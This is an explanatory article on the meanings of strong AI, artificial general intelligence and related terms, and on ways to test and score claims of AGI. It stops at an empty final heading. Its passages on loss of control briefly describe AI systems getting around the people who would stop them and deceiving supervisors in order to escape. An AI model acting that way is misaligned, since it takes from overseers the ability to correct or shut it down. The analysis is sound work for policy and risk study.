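# Using the Concepts of Strong AI and Artificial General Intelligence in Public Policy and Risk Discussion

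## What "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, which humans the system is compared with, and how much it must do without supervision. "Strong AI" is an older term with two meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Later writers often use it loosely for a machine with human-level general ability, which is nearly the same meaning as AGI. The sentence "strong AI is impossible" can therefore be a claim about consciousness or a forecast about the labour market, depending on the document.

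The systems now under discussion differ greatly from the chatbots of 2023. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that carry out long series of actions with software tools, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them.

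### Searle's distinction and the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of computer models of thought. Weak (or "cautious") AI is the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind. For example, psychologists can test a theory more rigorously by writing it as a program. Searle had no objection to this view. Strong AI is the view that the programmed computer is a mind, literally able to understand, and that its program explains how people understand. In this original sense, both terms refer to positions about computers rather than kinds of machine, and neither implies anything about how capable a machine is.

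His test case was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A human reader will infer that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions eating, and Schank's program could make inferences of the same sort. Enthusiasts concluded that the program understood the story. Searle asked what it would be like to do the program's work by hand:

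1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes.
2. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules "the program". He knows none of this.
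3. In time the rules become so good, and he so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
4. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. Yet he has done everything that a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces the reasoning to two claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).

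AI researchers had several replies. Some at Berkeley gave the "systems reply", which holds that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that no part of the system was outside him, and he would still know no Chinese. This is probably the weakest point in the argument, because Searle assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing that runs inside him can understand either. Defenders of the systems reply deny that assumption. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some of them from the camera. Another suggestion was that a program might copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man who opens and closes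 valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes would produce correct answers, but in his view neither the man nor the pipes would understand them.

Searle accepted that machines can think. He wrote that human beings are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could produce thought, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. He denied only that the right program is sufficient for thinking. He conceded that it would be reasonable for people to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just as they do, until they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

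The third step of the thought experiment matters most for policy. Searle assumes that the room performs perfectly and argues that understanding is still missing. His argument therefore implies no limit on what a computer can do. It does not support the claim, sometimes made by critics of AI, that a system without real understanding is bound to fail at unfamiliar tasks. That claim is a prediction about performance, which trials can confirm or refute.

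### How "strong AI" drifted

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions across 69 terms, records three meanings of "strong AI". One is Searle's. Another, familiar from AI textbooks, defines weak AI as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the hypothesis that machines that do so are really thinking. This keeps Searle's strong AI more or less intact, but changes weak AI from a way of doing psychology into a claim about how machines behave. That change makes it easy to take "strong" to describe machines that perform better. The third meaning uses "strong" in this way, with no reference to the mind, and covers both human-level AI and superintelligence.

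In his popular writing, the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for something very close to AGI and chose "narrow AI" as its opposite, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). In this usage, "strong" refers to breadth of ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) quotes a 2005 passage in which Kurzweil described narrow AI as performing a specific function that once required human intelligence, at human level or better.

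Scholars who know the history also mix the senses. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) credits Searle with the distinction but defines "strong" as "general" and "weak" as "narrow". It classes every existing system, including language models, as domain-specific and therefore weak, though "domain-specific" is a poor description of models that write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. Its category of "strong AI narratives" also includes both the expectation of superintelligence and the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's conviction, in 2022, that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. These are different beliefs, because Lemoine's claim was about LaMDA having a mind and would have been the same claim if LaMDA could do nothing but converse.

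*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, is a cruder example from defence writing. It introduces superintelligence and AGI as the same thing and gives "strong AI" as another name for it. A planner who adopts that usage can't use these terms to distinguish a machine that could replace an intelligence analyst from one that outthinks every analyst.

### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

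The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper on arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The evaluation organisation METR dates the paper to a Foresight conference on nanotechnology in November 1997. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each destabilise relations between the great powers. He used the phrase for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His definition therefore depends on whether a machine can replace a person in such work.

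Few people noticed, and the term entered general use by another route. In about 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, to 2005, but the publisher lists the hardcover as published on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright, so citations give different years.

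The editors had two reasons to avoid "strong AI" as a title. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a needless insult to the makers of a program such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion. "Strong AI" also had a fixed meaning in philosophy. Goertzel reports that meaning slightly wrongly, as the view that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one. Searle attacked a different claim, that the right program is sufficient for having a mind, regardless of what anyone should assume from behaviour.

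The new phrase was partly a protest against "narrow AI", meaning systems built for single areas such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. Pennachin and Goertzel complained in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, that the vast bulk of the field was building such systems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, 2024) that researchers took up "AGI" to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative. In her view, it split the field arbitrarily into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, and some of the supposedly limited projects later helped machine intelligence advance.

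None of the founders thought the label was exact. Goertzel conceded that "general" is problematic because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. In their introduction to a later volume, Wang and Goertzel listed the precise definition of AGI among the questions the field had to answer. Others have since looked for an operational definition, one that states which test or measurement decides whether a system has general intelligence. Fortune (2026), for example, describes a framework that divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains.

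The meaning of AGI has narrowed over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. They came to cover only cognitive tasks, and later only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, so a system can meet such a definition without being able to do physical work such as cooking.

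### Mind, capability and autonomy

These terms combine three questions: whether a machine has a mind, how widely and how well it performs, and how much it does on its own. A thermostat shows that the answers can differ. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that if this were true, strong AI could not be a science of the mind. Whether or not it has beliefs, a thermostat can run a heating system all winter without human approval, but it can do nothing else. Deep Blue performed at a much higher level with less autonomy. It played chess better than any human being, but people decided when it played and moved the pieces for it.

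A Google DeepMind framework has separate scales for capability and autonomy. Its performance levels, as Scientific American lists them, are "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". Its autonomy levels describe the system's role, from a tool through a consultant and a collaborator to an agent that acts by itself. Separate scales are useful to a regulator because the organisation that deploys a model has some choice about its autonomy even when it has none about its ability. OpenAI's charter combines the two, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, a model that could do every office job, but only with a supervisor approving each step, would not be AGI.

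Most such definitions, including the earliest, do not require a machine to have a mind. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be "conscious", as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine or a factory to planning a battle. Suppose a state puts such a system in charge of its arms factories. The engineers and managers lose their jobs, because the machine does the same work without tiring and the state can install as many copies as it has hardware for. The state also loses a check on its own conduct, since human workers slack off, make mistakes and resist senseless wars. The automated factories can start a rapid build-up on command. A rival with similar machines sees the build-up, fears falling behind and may strike first. The unemployment and the risk of war both result from what the system does, whether or not it feels or understands anything.

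Near the end of his paper, Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down. The comparison may hold for understanding, if understanding is a physical process like combustion. It does not hold for the products of thought. A simulated calculation yields a correct sum, and an army can carry out a battle plan produced by a machine that understands nothing.

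A machine could also have a mind without being very capable. One with the feelings and abilities of a mouse would threaten nobody's job, but it would raise a serious question about how people ought to treat it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) criticize defining AGI by outcomes because this leaves out consciousness and sentience, and they point out that such choices influence which research gets funded. They cite a researcher who knew of no grant offer in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. They are right that the choice of definition involves values as well as method. A definition by outcomes suits an analyst of accidents, unemployment or war, who needs to know what systems will do, but a legislator drafting rules on the moral status of AI systems would need one that includes consciousness and sentience.

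Autonomy bears on risk more directly. Analysts use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter. Loss of control requires a system that can act without step-by-step approval and is capable enough to get around the people who would stop it, but the system does not need a mind in Searle's sense.

### Superintelligence, transformative AI, general-purpose AI and frontier AI

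Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in a 1998 paper and popularised it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted a name for what might follow human-level AI, a subject the statistician I. J. Good had raised in 1965 with his idea of an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's definition, like Gubrud's, leaves open whether the system is conscious. Bostrom's term is unrelated to the capitalised label "Super Intelligence", which the US government told federal agencies in September 2026 to use for all AI, whatever its capability.

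The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy introduced it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It let a funder choosing between causes ask how much AI might change the world without first settling whether it would resemble a human being. A collection of narrow systems could qualify. Others have since defined the term differently. Among the definitions collected by the Institute for Law & AI, one requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, while another requires only potential effects that are significant and hard to reverse. Under either definition, the term is awkward as a legal trigger because nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until the transition is under way.

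"General-purpose AI" means AI that can perform many different tasks, whether or not it matches humans at any of them. Researchers had used the term before European Union legislators made it a legal category. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified systems by their intended purpose, so a model that customers could adapt to hundreds of purposes did not fit any category. Later that year, governments in the EU Council began to address this with provisions on general-purpose AI. "Foundation model", a term Stanford researchers coined in 2021, has a similar meaning but reflects the developer's perspective. It refers to a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to their own uses.

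Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term spread in 2023, when Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for "frontier" models that might endanger public safety and the British government built its AI Safety Summit around the term. Its purpose was to focus scrutiny on a few developers and exclude ordinary software. Some people define the frontier by comparing a model with its contemporaries, so a dangerous model leaves the category once better ones appear, even though it is still just as dangerous. Others use a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model; the Institute for Law & AI cites 10^26 as an example. This threshold is easy to define in advance, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do. A third group prefers a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do, or what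 its evaluators expect it to be able to do, and requires tests that can detect the capability in time.

A developer or a government can attach an if-then commitment to such a threshold before anyone reaches it. This is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event is observed, for example to keep a model from the public if it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such commitments appeal to people working under deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the right model of events. A minister who expects superintelligence within two years can sign the same commitment as a colleague who thinks it will never arrive, provided they agree on what would count as evidence of the capability.

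## Choosing a definition that can be tested

Phrases such as "human-level" and "a wide range of tasks" are so vague that two officials can accept the same definition of AGI, read the same test results and disagree about whether a system qualifies. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) attributes the problem to the comparison with humans. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set of tasks, a way to combine the results, or a limit on time and computing power. The paper concludes that "human-level intelligence" cannot be the basis of a theoretical definition. The problem is smaller for policy, because whoever writes the definition can choose and publish a comparison group, a task list, and a limit on time and computing power.

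### The choices a definer faces

The choice of comparison group alone can change whether a system passes a test. A system that translates contracts from Finnish into Portuguese better than 60% of professional translators is better at it than nearly everyone in the general population, since most people speak neither language, but worse than the best translators. Published definitions use comparison groups that range from ordinary adults to experts. Under one of the most demanding, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a full AGI must be able to perform roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously at expert level or beyond. No individual person could meet that standard, so it would be a poor way to judge when a machine can do an average office worker's job.

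Most definitions cover only mental work. In *Position* (2023), the paper behind Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. They observe that robots lag behind other AI systems, which is true but is no reason to think physical skill matters less. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that physical tasks are, on the face of it, no harder to test than mental ones. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed such a test, in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score, so a system with perfect cognitive marks and no body would get 50%.

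A definition must also specify whether it measures what a system can do in tests or what it does in use. Morris and colleagues prefer to measure potential, because deployment depends on law, ethics and public acceptance as well as ability. If a country banned AI from practising medicine, a definition based on deployment would rate the same model lower there than abroad. But potential can overstate what most users achieve with a system. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users found it hard to write good prompts. Security analysts should still consider potential, because a determined attacker will learn what ordinary users do not.

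If a definition includes autonomy, as the one in OpenAI's charter does, a company can take its product out of the category by adding an approval step, without changing the model. Rating autonomy on a separate scale, as Google DeepMind does, prevents this.

A testable definition must also say what counts as the system. Modern products combine a model with instructions, search tools, memory files and sometimes other models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole product, because developers often do not disclose the parts and a model tested alone may behave differently from the product people use. The paper concedes that this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Also, if a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its ability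 to search instead. The paper argues that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools as the machine.

### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". This measures the capacity to replace labour, which is what a finance or employment ministry wants to know, but the charter does not specify how to measure "most". It could refer to occupations, working hours or wages, and because pay is unequal, a system could meet the wage test but fail the hours test. "Humans" could mean the average worker in each occupation or the best. The wording also seems to include physical work, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI intended this, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

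The charter's definition leaves out abilities without a clear price. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though they accept that both have indirect economic value, through film sales or a chief executive's success. Unpaid care for children or elderly relatives is a harder case, because it is plainly work but the definition doesn't count it.

The vagueness matters because the charter attaches a promise to the term. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Without an agreed meaning for "most", outsiders cannot tell when the promise applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement of the company's later thinking, keeps AGI in OpenAI's mission but does not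 define it. The charter's definition suits a company describing its ambition, but a ministry could use it only after supplying the missing measurements.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson's "employment test" of 2005 is easier to apply. It measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably, which gives a figure that can be tracked over time instead of a single moment of arrival. "Acceptably" is a lower standard than "outperform", and probably more realistic, since an employer may well prefer an adequate machine to a better human who costs ten times as much. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes price in a separate category, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

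Some definitions use earnings instead of tasks as the test. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn this into $1 million within several months. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check such figures, which makes them attractive for contracts. But profit also depends on prices, competition and marketing. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent, and a highly intelligent system given away for free would earn nothing. Morris and colleagues add that rewarding only profit may encourage developers to build systems that pursue it at the expense of other things people value.

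Definitions that require a measurable effect on the economy are also met too late to provide a warning. By the time the national accounts show mass replacement of labour, the jobs have already gone. That delay is acceptable for a statistician or a tax authority.

### Google DeepMind's grid

"Levels of AGI" places each system in a grid. The columns are "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of mental tasks that includes learning new skills. The rows show performance:

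- "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- "Expert" means at least the 90th percentile.
- "Exceptional", which earlier versions called "Virtuoso", means at least the 99th.
- "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI". These chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the "Competent" level, but fell below that level on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

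On each task, the grid compares the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as fluent writers for English and working programmers for coding. This is a strict standard. Hardly any individual would reach the median of skilled people on most tasks, because hardly anyone has most of the skills. "Competent AGI", which the paper says best matches many existing definitions, therefore describes something more versatile than any normal person. The paper matches OpenAI's labour-replacement threshold to the higher "Exceptional" level.

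The paper does not specify what share of tasks a system must be able to do to count as general. It tentatively suggests a very high share, but below 100% since people are also inconsistent, and leaves the exact figure to future research. It describes what a benchmark should look like but does not propose one. The benchmark should be a collection of realistic tasks that testers keep adding to, including some that require a system to learn a skill or recognise when to ask for help. A claim that a system is general is then much easier to refute than to confirm, because a critic needs only to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, while a defender has to show success on most of a growing list.

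Another weakness of the original grid is that it treats generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it on several levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Their scale depends on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that sets the two scales side by side. A graded scale could distinguish a model that handles all office software from one that can also run a laboratory, whereas both might count as "general" on the original grid.

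The grid suits officials who need a common vocabulary for comparing systems, and it separates risks that a single threshold would group together. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job displacement around the "Expert" level and the most extreme dangers at the top two levels. They also expect some risks to shrink as performance improves, since a system at the "Expert" level makes fewer obvious mistakes. The grid cannot yet trigger a legal duty or a payment, because nobody has set the tasks or the passing score.

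### Ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks and colleagues do supply tasks and a scoring rule. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from decades of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The tasks resemble those psychologists set for people. In one, the system must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when told only whether each attempt is right. In another, it must recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

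| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

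On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only, and neither score is evidence about the models of late 2026. Anyone can grade a newer system, because the framework is a set of task descriptions rather than an automatic test. This format protects against developers training a model on the exact questions, but two graders can reach different totals.

The totals don't show how widely scores vary between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new information over the long term. Developers work around such gaps, for example by giving a model a very long context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) so that it can reread information it cannot retain. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. They expect long context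 windows to fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

The framework measures mental abilities common among educated adults. It leaves out physical skill and specialised professional knowledge, its examples are specific to English, and the paper states that the score does not directly predict automation. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Using human tests on machines raises a deeper doubt. Among people, abilities tend to go together, so a good result on a vocabulary test is also evidence of reasoning ability. GPT-5's profile shows that this inference is unsafe for AI. The framework suits researchers looking for a system's weaknesses and officials who want to know the basis for a claim of human-level ability, but it is poorly suited to estimating unemployment.

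Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, list a different set of ten faculties. Theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), but not mathematics as a separate category. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. A slow but otherwise perfect system could therefore lose up to 10 points under the other scheme but none under theirs.

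They replace the ideal of a well-educated adult with a sample of real adults who represent the population demographically and have completed at least upper secondary education. The machine and the people do the same tasks under the same conditions, an independent body checks the tests and the results, and the questions stay private. The result is a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty, with no overall score. A system might beat the median person in all ten faculties, or reach the 99th percentile in all ten, which would mean it could match almost anyone in the sample. They illustrate these profiles only with imaginary systems. As of March 2026, they still judged the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition too patchy to score a real system.

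### Learning new skills efficiently

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) summarises the AI researcher François Chollet's approach, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Chollet rejects performance as the measure. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They would score equally on a performance test, but the first would score far higher under Chollet's approach.

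His ARC-AGI puzzles put this into practice. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of a private set of problems that people solve easily. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, places an agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, where it has to work out the goal and how things behave. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the test's contents as the common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

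Progress since then has been rapid, but scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted company leaders to announce AGI in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) explains that OpenAI's harness preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If the pass mark were 90%, the model would qualify only with OpenAI's harness. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the higher score seems a fair measure of the whole product, while the lower one shows how much the product depends on preserved reasoning.

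Chollet's approach gives little credit for what a system already knows. A model that learned all of tax law in training and nothing afterwards would score badly, yet it could put tax advisers out of work. The approach suits researchers, and officials who worry about how a system will behave in conditions its developers did not foresee. Someone planning for next year's labour market would learn more from testing systems on the actual jobs.

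### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

A system tested in ten equally weighted domains might score 100% in nine and 0% in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0% because one of the scores is zero. If a law or contract sets the threshold for AGI at 80%, the system qualifies under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean, even though everyone agrees on what it can do.

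Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both rules as cases of one formula, the mean with exponent p. Each score is raised to the power p, the results are averaged, and that average is raised to the power 1/p. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. The smaller p is, the less a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another. The table shows how the imaginary system's overall score changes as its weak domain improves.

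| Rule | Weak domain at 0% | At 1% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 90.1% | 95% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 63% | 93% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 1% | 50% |

The geometric mean is less strict than its reputation suggests. The total is zero if any ability is completely absent, but raising that ability from 0% to 1%, a change users might not notice, can lift the total to 63%. Basing a decision on a geometric mean is therefore unwise when testers cannot reliably tell a score of zero from a very small one.

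Fourati's figures illustrate the difficulty. The paper, which uses an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, reports a geometric mean of 16%. But GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. The paper gets 16% because it replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, in effect one millionth of full marks. This floor is a technical convenience, but it determines the result here. The imaginary system would score 25% with the same floor and 50% with a floor of one thousandth.

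Fourati prefers to average the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Fourati notes in support that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where its best version reached about 18%. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and have no reason to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose arithmetic mean Fourati criticises, accept that a high overall score can hide a serious weakness. They warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a middle course, scoring each family of abilities by the worst result on any set of tests within it but keeping the families separate. A system must pass a threshold in each family to reach a given level.

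### Matching the rule to the question

For questions about labour across the whole economy, something close to an arithmetic mean is usually right. Employers can give a machine the work it does well and leave the rest to people, so a weakness in one area does not cancel a strength in another. The weights should follow hours or wages, because ten equally weighted mental abilities have no fixed relation to the jobs that exist. Workarounds should also count. If a model with a long context window can do a bookkeeper's job all year, the effect on the bookkeeper is the same as if the model had a real memory.

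Within a single job, the lowest score often matters more. If every job needed only one of the ten abilities, and equal numbers of workers relied on each, the imaginary system could do 90% of jobs. If every job needed all ten, it could do none of them alone, though it might still let one employee do the work of several. Real economies fall between these cases, so a ministry needs to study how tasks combine into jobs before it can estimate unemployment from a capability score.

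Safety involves at least two questions, and they call for opposite rules. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a system should look at its lowest score among the abilities the work requires. Excellent diagnosis does not make up for forgetting a patient's allergy. But an agency assessing whether a system is dangerous should look at its highest scores. A model that can help design a pathogen is a threat even if it fails at music and mental rotation, and a rule based on its weakest domain would wrongly classify it as harmless.

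*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises governments to ignore the AGI threshold and watch for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It notes that a system could endanger national security even if it fails to qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. Morris and colleagues make a related point about the order in which abilities arrive: a system that masters chemical engineering before it acquires sound ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Averaging the system's scores on those two abilities would hide this risk.

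Loss of control requires several abilities at once, such as planning over long periods, deceiving supervisors and operating computers unaided. For this risk, the lowest score is again informative, but only among the few abilities an escape would require, since a system that scores zero for rhythm could still escape.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Some scholars doubt that better tests will ever settle what AGI is. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in the 1950s that certain concepts, such as democracy and art, are "essentially contested", meaning that people who understand them keep disagreeing about what they cover. Calling a government democratic partly describes it and partly praises it, and since people value different things about democracy, more facts about the government will not resolve their disagreement.

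Aguilera Briones applies this account to AGI. "Intelligence" is a term of approval, it has many components that people can rank differently, and new cases keep changing how the word is used. The rival parties also know that they disagree, and each uses the dispute to its own advantage. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by classifying intelligence, like health and well-being, as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Anyone who measures intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having.

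The history of the field supports the argument up to a point. When researchers announced in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. Aguilera Briones also tests one claim against several families of definition, namely that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under Google DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain score or Chollet's approach, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on the replacement of workers. An obvious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that a single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring.

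It is less clear whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One is that the parties recognise a shared example from which their competing uses of the term derive, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Human intelligence might be that example, though people disagree about human intelligence too. The argument is also limited, because evidence fails to settle whether a system is AGI only as long as different definitions give different answers. People would have much less to disagree about if a system passed every test in this section, made coffee in a stranger's kitchen and did most paid work.

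A definition can be useful without capturing the true meaning of a word. Countries set an age of majority without claiming that everyone becomes mature on their eighteenth birthday. They need a threshold for contracts and voting, and they can set different ones for driving or alcohol. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the deliberate replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one "explication", and judged the result by its usefulness for the purpose at hand. On this view, an employment ministry and a biosecurity agency can define AGI differently without either being wrong.

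Critics answer that stipulating a definition does not remove the value judgments in it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that "Levels of AGI" set out to provide a neutral common language and ended by recommending tests of what people value beyond money. They are right, but this is an objection to hiding value judgments more than to stipulating a definition. Once the purpose of a definition is stated, others can argue about whether the purpose is good and whether the definition serves it. Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may revise it. A company that defines AGI and also announces its arrival does badly on several of these questions, even if its definition is technically sound.

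An employment ministry might define "AGI" for its five-year staffing forecast as a product, including the tools sold with it, that can complete tasks making up at least 80% of paid office hours. The product would have to match the median worker in each occupation, cost less than that worker's wage and need human approval no more than once a day. The 80% is arbitrary, and other ministries might prefer 60%, but a statistician could draw a sample of office tasks, test a product on them and report whether it passes. A biosecurity agency would have no use for the result, because a product could fail this test and still be able to design a virus.

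## Checking a claim that AGI has been reached

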